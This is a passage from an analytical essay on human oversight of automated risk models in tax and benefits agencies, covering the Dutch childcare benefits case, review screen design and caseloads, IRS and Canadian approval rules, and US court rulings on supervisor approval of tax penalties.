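The model selected people for review, but the law and official policy largely determined how severe the consequences could be. The opening conclusion of a later parliamentary inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending legislation laid the basis for much of the misery. The inquiry also found that the House of Representatives itself had pushed for a hard line on fraud.

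The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), supports this division of blame. It compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. Officials phoned the applicant or a third party, such as the childcare provider, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others.

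Two outside professors validated the study, but its comparison groups were weak. The rent benefit group proved unsuitable because many of those applicants had only just been checked. The childcare group consisted of people with high benefits, whom the agency also regarded as high-risk. Similar treatment may therefore mean that officials were equally harsh to two groups under suspicion. The study also did not examine whether the decisions were right.

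The model still caused harm of its own because it concentrated a harsh procedure on single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality, whereas random selection would have spread it across all kinds of families. The agency also passed risk scores to its fraud teams, although the accounting firm PwC later found that wider sharing of the scores had not directly led to cuts.

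Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. The strict rules let officials cut a benefit over missing paperwork, so this high rate doesn't show that the model was accurate. The agency then used the results to train the model further, which probably made it better at finding people who struggle with paperwork, whether or not they were entitled to the money. The agency also trained it on some randomly selected cases, which would have reduced this distortion but not removed it.

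Not telling reviewers what had raised an applicant's score had one possible benefit. A reviewer who didn't know that nationality had raised the score could not hold that against the applicant, though he also could not object to the model's use of nationality. The agency's study found no record of nationality in the files it sampled and concluded that nationality had played no part in the reviews. That conclusion is too strong, because a name can suggest where someone comes from.

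The over-representation of single parents was visible only to people who looked at the results as a whole, and the junior minister admitted in 2021 that the agency had not done this well enough. Better information for reviewers would not have solved that problem, because someone who sees one application at a time cannot detect such a pattern.

Some critics therefore want to stop this kind of profiling. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality" in its subtitle. A halt would end a bias that reviewers of single cases can't detect, but the agency would still have to choose whom to check. If it chose at random, it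 would probably find fewer errors per review and disturb more people whose applications were correct.

### What the review screen should show

In a 2021 pilot with 500 rent benefit applications, the Dutch agency replaced the score with simple indicators, such as an applicant changing the rent three times in quick succession. The reviewer knew which indicator had led to the selection and told the applicant. The reviewer could then see that a tenant might not know which figure to enter, and help them.

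*Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) argues that the opacity of machine-learning models is often at odds with meaningful oversight, and that the methods for explaining them have significant limitations. *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) reports that the Australian tax office has acknowledged that its staff are becoming less able to explain AI-driven results.

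A good screen gets around part of this difficulty by showing the facts behind a flag. An official can check whether two wage figures differ without knowing how much weight the model gave to the difference. For a paused refund, the screen might contain the following:

| On the screen | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the score | Wages on the return are €7,000 below the employer's report | The difference has an innocent explanation |
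| Data sources and dates | Employer's report of 3 February; a correction of 20 March is not yet in the model | The model used an old figure |
| Known weak spots | Only 12 percent of such flags prove right for people with two employers | The model is unreliable for this group |
| Evidence in the taxpayer's favour | Payslips match the return; no errors in the past five years | The model left out relevant documents |

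Each reason the system gives needs a link to the document that supports it. Without that link, an explanation may only make the official more willing to agree with the system, a risk that the studies of explanations suggest.

Reviewers need dates and sources for the taxpayer's own documents as well as for the agency's data. If a screen shows "no reply received" when the reply is in another system, even a careful official will make the wrong decision. The screen should show which systems were searched and when.

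Warnings about the model's weaknesses should appear only on the cases they apply to. Officials soon stop reading a general notice that the model can make mistakes, but a warning that it is less reliable for people with two employers is useful when they are reviewing such a case.

Developers build these models to find errors, so it is easy to leave evidence in the taxpayer's favour out of what reviewers see. But the model may already use some of that evidence. In the Dutch model, some facts lowered an application's risk score, so the agency could have shown them to reviewers without building anything new.

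All this takes longer to read than a single score. The agency can save officials time by putting the main reason and the best contrary evidence at the top and linking to the rest, but it can't expect them to check more facts in the same time.

### Whether to show the score first

An official who sees a score of 0.94 before he opens the file may read everything in it as confirmation. To prevent this, an agency could have officials write down a provisional view before they see the score, as in unaided casework, but for every case instead of a small sample.

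The Dutch reviewers also worked without the score, but they never learned the reason for the selection, so they could not check it. Hiding a score for the first few minutes can protect a reviewer's independence, but the reviewer needs to know the reasons before deciding.

Delaying the score also has drawbacks. If writing down a provisional view takes five minutes, 40,000 cases a year require an extra 3,333 hours, the work of more than two full-time reviewers. Without the model's reasons, an official may spend his time on the wrong part of the file. And once he has written down a view, he may defend it against a correct flag, which would raise the false override rate.

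Hiding the score also achieves little if reviewers receive only flagged cases, because they can guess that the score is high. To prevent this, the agency has to mix in returns that the model did not flag. Adding one unflagged return for every four flagged ones increases the caseload by a quarter, but it also helps the agency find errors that the model misses.

A reasonable compromise is to turn the reasons into neutral questions and hide the score until the official has answered them. For example, the screen might show the question "Do the wages on the return match the employer's latest report?" This still directs the official's attention without suggesting an answer.

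Delaying the score is most useful when the official has to exercise judgment, for example in deciding whether a taxpayer was careless. It matters less when the official only has to compare two numbers. An agency could test this by randomly varying when reviewers see the score and comparing how many planted errors they catch.

### How much time each case gets

Suppose an agency has 25 reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for reviews, or 37,500 hours in total. If the model flags 40,000 cases a year, reviewers have an average of about 56 minutes for each. If the agency lowers the threshold and flags rise to 120,000, the average falls to less than 19 minutes.

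Reading a return and its documents might take 15 minutes, checking the data sources 10, speaking to the taxpayer 15, and writing down the decision and its reasons 15. The total, 55 minutes, just fits the smaller caseload. With 19 minutes, an official can read the file and do little else.

A reviewer short of time would probably give up contact with the taxpayer first, although it would often provide information the model did not have. In the Dutch agency's sample, 407 people whose applications the model had selected did not reply fully, or at all, to a request for information. The agency sent only 115 of them a reminder. The study does not attribute this to a lack of time, but a hurried office is likely to skip reminders.

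An agency with 120,000 flags has four basic choices:

| Choice | Time per reviewed case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags: raise the threshold until 40,000 remain | 56 minutes | More errors go unnoticed among the other 80,000 |
| Sampling: review 40,000 of the 120,000 | 56 minutes | The other 80,000 get no human check |
| More staff: employ 75 reviewers | 56 minutes | Salaries and training for 50 more people |
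| Review in name only: keep 25 reviewers for all the cases | Under 19 minutes | Officials approve flags they have not properly checked |

Flagging fewer returns is often the best choice, because the extra flags are usually the weakest. Suppose 30 percent of the 40,000 highest-scoring returns contain an error, but only 5 percent of the next 80,000 do. Tripling the number of flags then adds 4,000 returns with errors and 76,000 false alarms, bringing the total false alarms to 104,000. If hurried reviewers fail to clear one false alarm in ten, they wrongly act against 10,400 taxpayers. The agency may therefore harm more honest taxpayers than it finds additional errors.

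Sampling suits outputs that do little harm and that the agency can easily reverse, such as a letter asking someone to check a figure. It is a poor choice for refund refusals, because the unreviewed ones become fully automated decisions, which require legal authority and safeguards. It can also be unfair, since two people with the same facts may be treated differently depending on whether an official reviewed their file. The agency could instead drop the flags it doesn't review, but then it would do better to review the strongest flags than a random third.

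Hiring more reviewers preserves both the flags and the time to review them, but it is slow, especially for an agency like the IRS that has recently lost many experienced employees.

The Dutch agency sensibly limited its selections to the number its staff could handle, but time to review a case is of limited use to an official who doesn't know what to check.

### Targets that punish slow review

Even an agency with enough reviewers can make careful review impossible by setting the wrong targets. Suppose an official has six hours a day for reviews and must finish 20 cases. Agreeing with a flag takes him 10 minutes, while rejecting it takes 40, because he has to call the taxpayer and write down his reasons. He can reject five flags and agree with 15 in 350 minutes, but a sixth rejection would take him past six hours.

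If only 30 percent of flags are right, as in the earlier example, about 14 of the official's 20 cases are false alarms. Even if he recognises all 14, he can reject only five without missing his target. His manager may see the 15 accepted flags and conclude that the model is right three-quarters of the time, although the quota produced that figure.

Financial targets can have a similar effect. According to Amnesty International, the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. Clearing an honest parent did not help meet that target, even if the reviewer did it quickly.

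Abolishing every time limit would not help taxpayers, who may need the refund or benefit that the agency is holding back. It is better to set a deadline for the whole queue, and to add staff or reduce the number of flags when the team can't meet it. The manager should allow individual officials more time for cases that require a phone call, and not count the days they spend waiting for the taxpayer's documents. The manager should also check a random sample of the quickest approvals, because some officials may be keeping up by approving cases without opening the documents.

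## Which rank decides what

A reviewer who finds a mistake needs permission to correct it, and in a tax agency permission usually depends on rank. "The person in charge of the AI" can mean any of three people: the official who can overrule the machine's output in a taxpayer's case, the accountable official who can approve a system for use, or the person who can excuse a system from a safeguard the rules require, such as testing before launch.

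An official who decides a case has to know the file. An official who approves a system has to be able to delay its launch, pay for repairs and answer for the results. The power to exempt a system from a safeguard is safest with someone who gains nothing from an early launch. A rule that requires "a senior official" for all three powers will probably give at least one of them to the wrong person.

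### The approval chain at the IRS

The AI policy that the IRS added to its manual in February 2026 covers approvals and exemptions in detail. For example, once a project to build a model that ranks small-business returns for audit has a purpose, requirements and funding, an accountable official must approve it. This official is generally an executive or manager, or someone formally acting as one. The official then checks the model against the list of uses that the IRS presumes to be high-impact. Audit selection is on the list, so the project team must carry out all seven minimum practices unless the official argues otherwise. The official may accept the remaining risk and let the model into operation only after the AI Assurance Team has reviewed that work and recorded the outcome. The IRS enters the official's name and the date in its inventory of AI uses.

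The manual does not expressly let the assurance team block a launch. The team's task of ensuring that the practices meet IRS policy implies some influence, and an official who went ahead after a bad review would do so on the record, but the decision would still be the official's.

Suppose the official concludes that the model is not high-impact, because auditors read every return before they choose. He must justify this in writing to the Chief Data and Analytics Officer. The assurance team gives a second opinion, and the Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board, an internal committee, makes the final decision. The Chief Data and Analytics Officer co-chairs the board and can separately override the official's conclusion. The manual does not cover disagreements between the officer and the board.

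This second look applies only to systems on the list. The official also judges whether a system matches anything on the list, and the manual requires no second opinion on that. He could hardly claim that the audit model doesn't match, but he has more discretion over a model that decides which debtors get a phone call. He still has to record his conclusion in the inventory, where someone might question it. However, GAO recommended that the IRS introduce quality checks for inventory entries and make clearer to staff that every AI use belongs there, so the inventory may not be a reliable place to find a missing review.

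The Treasury's Chief AI Officer decides whether to exempt a system from a safeguard. The accountable official first drafts a risk assessment for that system, which must show that following the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Before the decision, the assurance team checks the request and the board discusses it with the official. The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate this power to anyone at the IRS, must certify each year that the exemption is still necessary, and may revoke it at any time.

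Pilots have an easier route because the board can let a high-impact pilot run without one or more safeguards, which keeps the decision inside the IRS. This makes sense because some tests are only possible on live cases. But the manual counts a pilot as operational use, so it can affect real taxpayers, and sets no maximum size or length. A project team that expects trouble getting a waiver therefore has an incentive to call its system a pilot.

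| Decision | Who proposes it | Who reviews it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a system into use | Project team | Assurance team, if the system is high-impact | Accountable official |
| Treat a presumed high-impact system as ordinary | Accountable official | Assurance team | Board |
| Run a high-impact pilot without a safeguard | Accountable official | Assurance team | Board, with certification by the Chief Data and Analytics Officer |
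| Waive a safeguard for a deployed system | Accountable official | Assurance team and board | Treasury's Chief AI Officer |
| Reject an output about one taxpayer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Ordinary approvals stay low in the hierarchy by design. OMB, the White House budget office, wants agency heads to be able to let officials throughout their agencies accept risk, so that the agencies can act quickly. The number of projects is another reason. The IRS reported 68 AI projects in February 2024 (TIGTA, 2025), and its reported total has more than tripled since. A central board that tried to approve everything would soon be approving documents without reading them.

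The rule on waivers protects individual safeguards better than it protects the safeguards as a whole. Excusing one model from one test now requires the Treasury's consent. Yet the IRS's *Interim Policy for AI Governance* (2025), a March 2025 memorandum from the acting Chief Data and Analytics Officer, suspended the agency's entire 2024 guidance on AI governance. The memorandum came seven weeks after a presidential order on removing barriers to AI, so the decision may have come from higher up.

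### The missing rank of the reviewer

The manual sets no rank for the person who checks an output about one taxpayer. It adopts the federal requirement of human oversight without making it more specific. It forbids staff to use generative AI for binding determinations on taxpayer rights "without proper oversight", but doesn't define "proper" or specify which grade of employee may disagree with a model's output. It also repeats the federal principle that agencies should define human roles clearly, but defines those roles only for approvals, not for individual cases.

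The omission is partly reasonable, because a single policy covers chatbots, refund filters and audit models, and the right reviewer differs for each. Other parts of the IRS manual also govern who may close an audit or release a refund. But authority to close an audit does not necessarily include authority to close it against a model's recommendation. If nobody has written down whether it does, a cautious employee will ask his manager, and the answer will depend on the manager's attitude to the model.

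Germany's tax code goes further. Section 88(5), which covers the risk management systems that sort returns, requires that officials examine the cases the system selects and be able to choose any other case for a full examination. For taxes that the states collect on the federal government's behalf, the states' highest finance authorities settle the details of the system in agreement with the federal finance ministry. The code therefore puts the most senior authorities in control of the system, but lets officials of any grade examine a case that it scored as low risk. It is less explicit about whether an official may drop a case the system has selected.

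### Canada's impact levels

In Canada, the more harm a system could do, the more senior the decision-maker must be. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, a senior executive, is responsible for assessing each system before launch. The assessment places the system on one of four levels. The table shows the requirements in the directive's 2023 version. A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

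| Level | Typical effect of a decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who makes the final decision in a case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | None | The system may | Nobody specified |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | At least one | The system may | Nobody specified |
| III | Lasting and hard to reverse | At least one | A person | Deputy head |
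| IV | Permanent | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out the proposals it had put out for consultation. Under these, the assistant deputy minister would approve systems at Levels I and II, people could override those systems, and departments would have to document overrides and use them to find faults. Some of the proposals seem to have become binding. For example, the current assessment instructions refer to a duty to approve the assessment itself, which was one of the proposals. A department that relies on the 2023 table for a Level I or II system should check the current appendix before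 launching without an executive's approval.

A department works out the level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk score can reach 169 points. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points available for risk reduction, it may take 15 percent off its risk score.

That discount can change who decides. Suppose a system scores 88 risk points, or 52 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns 62 points for its precautions, the risk score falls to 74.8, or 44 percent, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 table, it no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a human decision in each case. Some credit for precautions makes sense because good ones reduce risk, but a department can earn the points by consulting people and protecting privacy,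 neither of which replaces an official who reads the file.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is correct. For questions about risk, not knowing therefore lowers the level. A second assessment just before launch should fill some of these gaps, and departments have to publish the result. From Level II upwards, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also requires a review by outside experts, who may notice an answer that is too favourable.

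Canada's directive has one clear advantage over the American rules. In the United States, an agency can argue that a model is not high-impact because an official makes the real decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* rules out that argument by including systems that only give an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary. It also covers many systems that follow rules written by people, though not those that only apply clear statutory criteria or do calculations. Exceptions need the consent of the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer, and then go to a government-wide review board. As with the American waiver, the decision is made outside the organisation that wants the exception.

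None of this binds the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), because the law that created the agency excludes it from the directive. The CRA could still adopt the requirements through an agreement with the Secretariat. According to AI Today's *CRA discloses AI use*, a summary of a Global News report, the agency uses AI to score every individual and corporate return for audit risk, sends high-risk returns to human auditors, and lets no automated system make final decisions on personal files. Taxpayers can't learn from this how senior the person making the decision is or whether that person may drop a high-risk return on their own authority.

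Even if the directive did apply, its levels would not determine who should decide an individual case, because they apply to whole systems. The same refund filter may hold back a refund of €80 for one taxpayer and €80,000 for another. A tax agency therefore also needs limits on which cases each rank can decide.

### What seniority adds

Unlike a reviewer, an executive can commit the agency to moving staff, delaying a launch or correcting a mistake that affected a group of taxpayers. This is a strong argument for having executives approve systems. Seniority matters less in individual cases, because an agency can give a junior official written authority to bind it up to a set amount.

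Defenders of seniority also argue that senior people can better withstand pressure. A new auditor may hesitate to reject a model's recommendation if his manager favours the model. An executive has more standing but faces different pressure, which may be no weaker. At the IRS, where the chief executive has promoted an "AI-first" agency, an accountable official who refuses to approve a prominent system is contradicting his superior. For the junior auditor, a simpler solution than moving the decision upwards is for the agency to state in writing that he may reject an output and that it won't count an honest, reasoned rejection against him.

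Like the Allegheny County hotline workers, front-line tax specialists usually know the case better than senior officials do, because they have read the documents and perhaps spoken to the taxpayer. The Dakar valuations show that closeness to a case doesn't always bring expertise, but a senior official without the file has neither the closeness nor the expertise.

US administrative law has long had to deal with this distance. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the deciding official must consider the evidence. The Court allowed subordinates to sift and analyse it first. If an AI system now does the sifting, an executive who reads only its summary cannot question it as he could a subordinate, or find out which pages raised doubts. He needs a specialist who has read the originals.

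Senior time is also scarce. Suppose an agency has 40,000 flagged returns a year and a manager must spend six minutes approving each decision. That takes 4,000 hours, the work of almost three full-time managers, and six minutes is hardly enough to find anything. If managers instead review only the 800 largest cases for 45 minutes each, they need 600 hours and have time to read the main documents.

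Agencies sometimes require a manager's approval only when an official disagrees with the model, as the hotline in Allegheny County did for its highest scores. This makes agreeing easier, even when it does more harm than disagreeing would. A manager should review a €2 million assessment whether the auditor accepts or rejects the model's figure. The rank needed to approve a decision should therefore depend mainly on its effect on the taxpayer and the treasury.

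### Revenue targets and separation of duties

A recovery target like the Dutch tax authority's gives a manager a reason to trust a model that finds more money. Congress recognised the danger of such targets long before agencies used machine learning in this way. Section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 bars the IRS from using records of tax enforcement results to evaluate employees or set quotas for them.

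The American ban does not remove the conflict at system level. The IRS makes the accountable official answerable for the "mission outcome" of an AI use, which for an audit model includes the tax it helps to find. The same official accepts the risk of false alarms, which fall mostly on taxpayers. There is a case for combining the roles, since an official who is responsible for the results has a reason to fix a bad model, but he has less reason to do so if the model raises revenue by wearing down honest people who would rather pay than dispute the bill.

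The usual remedy is separation of duties, so that no single person can propose, approve and check the same action. The IRS chain separates these duties for waivers, which the Treasury decides, but the separation is less complete elsewhere. The Chief Data and Analytics Officer is responsible for promoting AI across the agency and also reviews claims that a system is not high-impact. The assurance team draws its members from several business units, so some of them may work for units that want the system. An agency could strengthen the separation by excluding members who work for the unit concerned and letting the team report disagreements directly to the Treasury.

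In individual cases, a second official helps only if he forms his own opinion. Suppose two officials each catch 60 percent of a model's wrong outputs. Together they miss 16 percent if they work independently, but 40 percent, the same as one official alone, if the second trusts the first. If both look at the same score and the same AI summary, they are likely to miss a share between these figures, because they can be misled in the same way.

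### A refund hold, an assessment and a fraud referral

A reviewer should be able to release a small held refund without a manager's approval. If a manager's check costs €20, reviewers wrongly release 5 percent of held refunds, and the manager would catch half of those mistakes, the check saves an average of 2.5 percent of the refund. It therefore saves more than it costs only for refunds above €800. For a €600 refund, it saves an average of €15, which is less than its cost even before counting the harm of a longer wait. The agency should apply the reviewer's limit to the total value of linked claims, because a fraud ring may file a thousand claims of €600 each.

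Keeping a refund on hold should become harder as time passes. The reviewer could, for example, extend the hold for 30 days, after which the team manager would have to look at the file and either release the money or give a reason for keeping it. The manager would then spend time on the cases where delay does the most damage, and a reviewer who is afraid to decide could not leave the taxpayer waiting indefinitely.

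A large assessment needs more than one person. Suppose a model proposes adding €2 million to a company's tax, but the auditor has read the contracts and thinks the right figure is zero. The auditor should draft the decision, because he knows the evidence. A senior technical specialist from outside the team, whose performance review doesn't depend on the amount assessed, should then examine the contracts without relying on the model's summary. If the two agree, a manager with authority to commit the agency can sign.

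The same procedure should apply if the auditor accepts the €2 million. It should also apply if he wants to drop it, because a company that could save so much has a motive to bribe whoever decides. If the specialist and the auditor disagree, the manager has to read the disputed evidence himself or send the question to the agency's lawyers. He should not restore the model's figure just to break the tie.

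A fraud referral sends the taxpayer's case to criminal investigators, and the agency cannot fully undo the suspicion by closing the case later. The score is also weaker evidence here, because a model trained to find errors does not measure intent. Suppose it flags 200 returns, of which 60 contain errors, 15 of them deliberate. If the agency referred every flagged return, it would put 185 people under suspicion who had made an honest mistake or no mistake.

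A proposal to refer a case for fraud should come from a specialist who has investigated it, and a fraud lawyer or an equally independent official should have to agree that there is evidence of intent apart from the score. Either should be able to stop the referral, regardless of the manager's targets. Because either could use this power to protect a guilty friend, someone outside both units should check a sample of the stopped cases. The ordinary civil audit can continue in the meantime, so the treasury can still collect the tax if the case is not referred.

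## Supervisor approval of tax penalties in the United States

Since 1998, most tax penalties in the United States have required a supervisor's written approval. Taxpayers have often challenged missing or late approvals in court, and the rulings show what judges expect of such an approval.

Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher-level official, has "personally approved (in writing)" that determination. Assessing a penalty means formally recording it as a debt, which lets the IRS collect it. If the approval is missing or late, the taxpayer escapes the penalty even if they deserved it.

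The Treasury and the IRS described the rule's origins when they proposed regulations on it in the Federal Register (2023). The Senate Finance Committee was concerned that some penalties went out without a supervisor's approval. It wanted penalties to "only be imposed where appropriate and not as a bargaining chip". Suppose an agent claims that a taxpayer owes another $50,000 but has weak evidence. The agent could threaten a 20 percent penalty ($10,000) and offer to drop it if the taxpayer accepts the bill. A frightened taxpayer might then pay tax he doesn't owe.

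The committee's two aims require checks at different times. The supervisor can stop a wrong penalty at any time before the IRS assesses it, but to stop an agent from using a penalty as a threat, she has to step in before the agent proposes it to the taxpayer.

### Penalties that a computer calculates

The statute exempts some penalties by name, including those for filing or paying late. It also exempts "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means". The leading case on this exception is *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (Lauber, 2019), a decision of the US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS.

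The Walquists, a married couple in Minnesota, reported income of $94,114 for 2014 and deducted $87,648, arguing that US currency is not lawful money. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment benefits. IRS software detected the discrepancy and sent them a letter proposing $13,832 in tax and a 20 percent penalty of $2,766. When they did not reply, the software sent a formal notice for the same amounts. No IRS examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out.

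Judge Albert Lauber held that the penalty did not need a supervisor's approval because no individual had determined it. The software had applied a formula under which the penalty is due if someone understates his tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is greater. If the computer counted as an individual, the court would have had to identify its supervisor, a prospect Lauber rejected by quoting *King Lear*, "that way madness lies". He added that a penalty no human had reviewed could hardly be used as a bargaining chip.

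This is a natural reading of the statute, but it serves only one of the committee's aims. A computer doesn't threaten anyone, but it can impose the wrong penalty, and the Walquists' was too high. The software had calculated their tax from what employers and others reported, without allowing for the income the couple had effectively declared. The IRS's lawyers reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444 only after the couple went to court. The Walquists' arguments were nonsense, and the court fined them $12,500 for making them. But if they had ignored the notice, the IRS would have assessed the higher amounts.

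The formula also leaves out a legal defence. A taxpayer who had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith owes no penalty, but he has to raise this defence with the IRS.

In another case, the U.S. Tax Court applied the exception to a penalty that a computer had assessed on a company for filing its return late.

The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (T.D. 10017), the final regulations of December 2024, keep a broad exception for automatic penalties, which do not need a supervisor's approval. A penalty is automatic if an IRS computer program generates the notice that proposes it. It stops being automatic, and needs approval, if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge before the IRS issues a formal notice or assesses the penalty. If the taxpayer only asks for more time and sends nothing further, the penalty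 remains automatic.

The exemption also applies if the taxpayer objects but no employee considers the objection. One commenter warned that this could let the IRS ignore letters. The IRS answered that its policy of full and fair consideration should prevent this, and that if no employee made the decision, there would be no supervisor to approve it. The second point is logical, but taxpayers then lose the supervisor's check when the agency has failed to read their letters.

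As a result, the most automated penalties get the least supervision. Suppose software proposes 10,000 penalties, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 300 of the people wrongly penalised object. Supervisors see at most 300 of the 1,000 mistakes. The other 700 people may have moved house, misunderstood the letter or decided that objecting wasn't worth the trouble. The GDPR, by contrast, applies its special rules for automated decisions when no person is involved.

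The exception also gives the IRS a reason to remove people from the process, because a penalty needs a supervisor's approval if an employee makes the decision. The Treasury reasonably argues that approving every computer-generated penalty would disrupt the process. Supervisors would probably also sign in bulk. A manager could instead check a sample of notices before the software sends them, though section 6751(b) doesn't require this. The fault in the Walquists' notice came from the way the program calculated tax, so a sample might well have exposed it.

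### When the supervisor must sign

A contested audit can take years. The agent usually sends a "30-day letter", which proposes the tax and penalty and lets the taxpayer ask for a review by the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals. If the taxpayer and the IRS don't settle, the IRS issues a notice of deficiency. The taxpayer has 90 days to petition the Tax Court before the IRS can assess the tax or penalty.

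Section 6751(b) requires approval before assessment but sets no earlier deadline. In 2016 the Tax Court held that approval at any time before assessment was enough. The following year, in *Chai v. Commissioner*, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit required approval before the notice of deficiency, because the supervisor can no longer stop the penalty once the notice is issued. In 2019 the Tax Court moved the deadline earlier, requiring approval before the 30-day letter, and in 2020 it required approval before any letter formally telling the taxpayer that the agency had decided on a penalty.

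These deadlines cancelled penalties that were otherwise justified. In a 2018 case described in the Federal Register, the Tax Court wrote that a taxpayer's "fraud is evident" but did not uphold the fraud penalty, because the IRS had not obtained approval in time. In 2022 and 2023, three appeals courts rejected the Tax Court's early deadline because it had no basis in the statute. The 2024 regulations also reject it:

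| How the penalty arises | Latest time for written approval |
|---|---|
| It appears in a notice that lets the taxpayer go to the Tax Court before assessment | The day the IRS mails the notice |
| The IRS's lawyers first raise it after the taxpayer has gone to the Tax Court | The day they ask the court to impose it |
| The Tax Court cannot review it before assessment, for example because the taxpayer has agreed to it | Any time before assessment |

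Most people who commented on the proposed regulations opposed these deadlines, and some wanted approval before the 30-day letter. One of the examples in the regulations supports their case. An agent sends a taxpayer a report that includes a penalty, the taxpayer signs it, and the supervisor then approves the penalty. The regulations treat this approval as timely. If the agent had used the penalty as a threat, the threat would already have worked. The supervisor would also have little reason to question a penalty that the taxpayer had accepted.

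The Treasury replied that a supervisor who decides later knows more, because she can consider the taxpayer's defence. It argued that early deadlines would not prevent bargaining, since they were tied to written communications and an agent could make a threat by phone. It pointed out that no commenter had given a specific example of bargaining, and that no court had found that an IRS employee tried it.

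The lack of examples is weak evidence, because a taxpayer who gives in to a threat normally settles without going to court. But the argument about information is strong. A supervisor who signs before hearing the taxpayer may feel committed to the penalty. For large penalties, the IRS could require two approvals, one before the agent offers an agreement and another after the taxpayer has replied. That would take more of the supervisor's time, but it would serve both of Congress's aims.

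In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit joined the other appeals courts. Bernard Swift, a doctor who owned a chain of clinics, and his wife had deducted payments to insurance companies he had set up. The court agreed with the IRS that the deductions were improper. On 31 December 2015 the IRS agent had sent the couple's lawyer a letter proposing a 20 percent penalty, with a form for agreeing to it. The agent's supervisor approved the penalty on 4 January, the next working day. The court held that her approval was in time because it came before the notice of deficiency, which was sent in March.

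The Fifth Circuit conceded that its reading "may be less effective" at preventing agents from threatening unjustified penalties. It still expected some deterrent effect, because agents know a supervisor will eventually see what they propose. That is plausible if supervisors sometimes refuse, but a supervisor who always approves would do little to deter agents.

The Swifts asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their *Reply Brief* (2026) quoted the warning in *Chai* that approval just before assessment "would do nothing to stem the abuses" Congress had in mind. The regulations still allow approval that late when the taxpayer has agreed to the penalty. The government's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) argued that the Swifts would lose under every appeals court's rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Bloomberg Tax,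 *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval*, 2026). In September 2025 the Eleventh Circuit had also found a supervisor's approval timely and upheld the penalties (Bloomberg Government, *Case*, 2025).

In August 2021 the IRS added a passage to its manual telling agents to get a supervisor's approval before sending a letter that invites the taxpayer to agree to a penalty. It deleted the passage in October 2025. Sauer and colleagues described the advice as a way to avoid litigation while the government challenged the Tax Court's deadlines. That may be why the IRS wrote it, but the advice also protected taxpayers.

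### Who may approve

Under the regulations, an employee's immediate supervisor is anyone responsible for reviewing that employee's penalty proposals, whatever their title, as long as nobody else has to approve the proposals first. A "higher level official" is anyone directed by their job duties or the IRS manual to approve such proposals. The official must outrank the employee who proposed the penalty, but not necessarily that employee's supervisor. In a large audit, the manager of one issue and the manager of the whole case may therefore both be able to approve the same penalty.

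Critics said this was so vague that people who manage nobody could approve penalties. Some wanted to limit approval to the person who directly supervises the agent's work, and others wanted to limit it to a small group of senior managers. The IRS replied that the approver should be someone who knows the penalty side of the case, and that stricter formalities would cancel deserved penalties. The IRS is right about the knowledge an approver needs.

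The definition does less to make the approver independent. In another example in the regulations, a supervisor reads a draft report, notices that the agent has not considered a certain penalty, and emails her to "add a section 6662(d) penalty if the math checks out". The agent checks and adds it. The agent counts as the person who first proposed the penalty, so the supervisor may approve it. Both have considered the penalty, but the supervisor is approving her own suggestion.

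A supervisor's refusal to approve a penalty doesn't bind the IRS. If the taxpayer later goes to the Tax Court, an IRS lawyer can raise the same penalty there with the approval of the lawyer's own supervisor. This is reasonable when new facts emerge. For example, in a dispute over a $44.9 million deduction, the IRS first asserted a civil fraud penalty against Palmwood Holdings in its answer to the court petition, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Clarifies Supervisory Approval Requirements for Penalties Asserted in Pleadings*. But it also gives the IRS a second chance at approval even when nothing has changed.

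The approval can take almost any written form. The regulations require no signature or particular words, and a signed cover memorandum that sends the file to Appeals and mentions the penalty is enough. An appeals court has accepted a stamp. Some commenters asked for digital signatures with an automatic time stamp, which the IRS called a possible best practice but refused to require. The refusal was a missed opportunity, because a time stamp costs little and would settle many arguments about when someone signed.

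### Whether courts ask how carefully the supervisor reviewed

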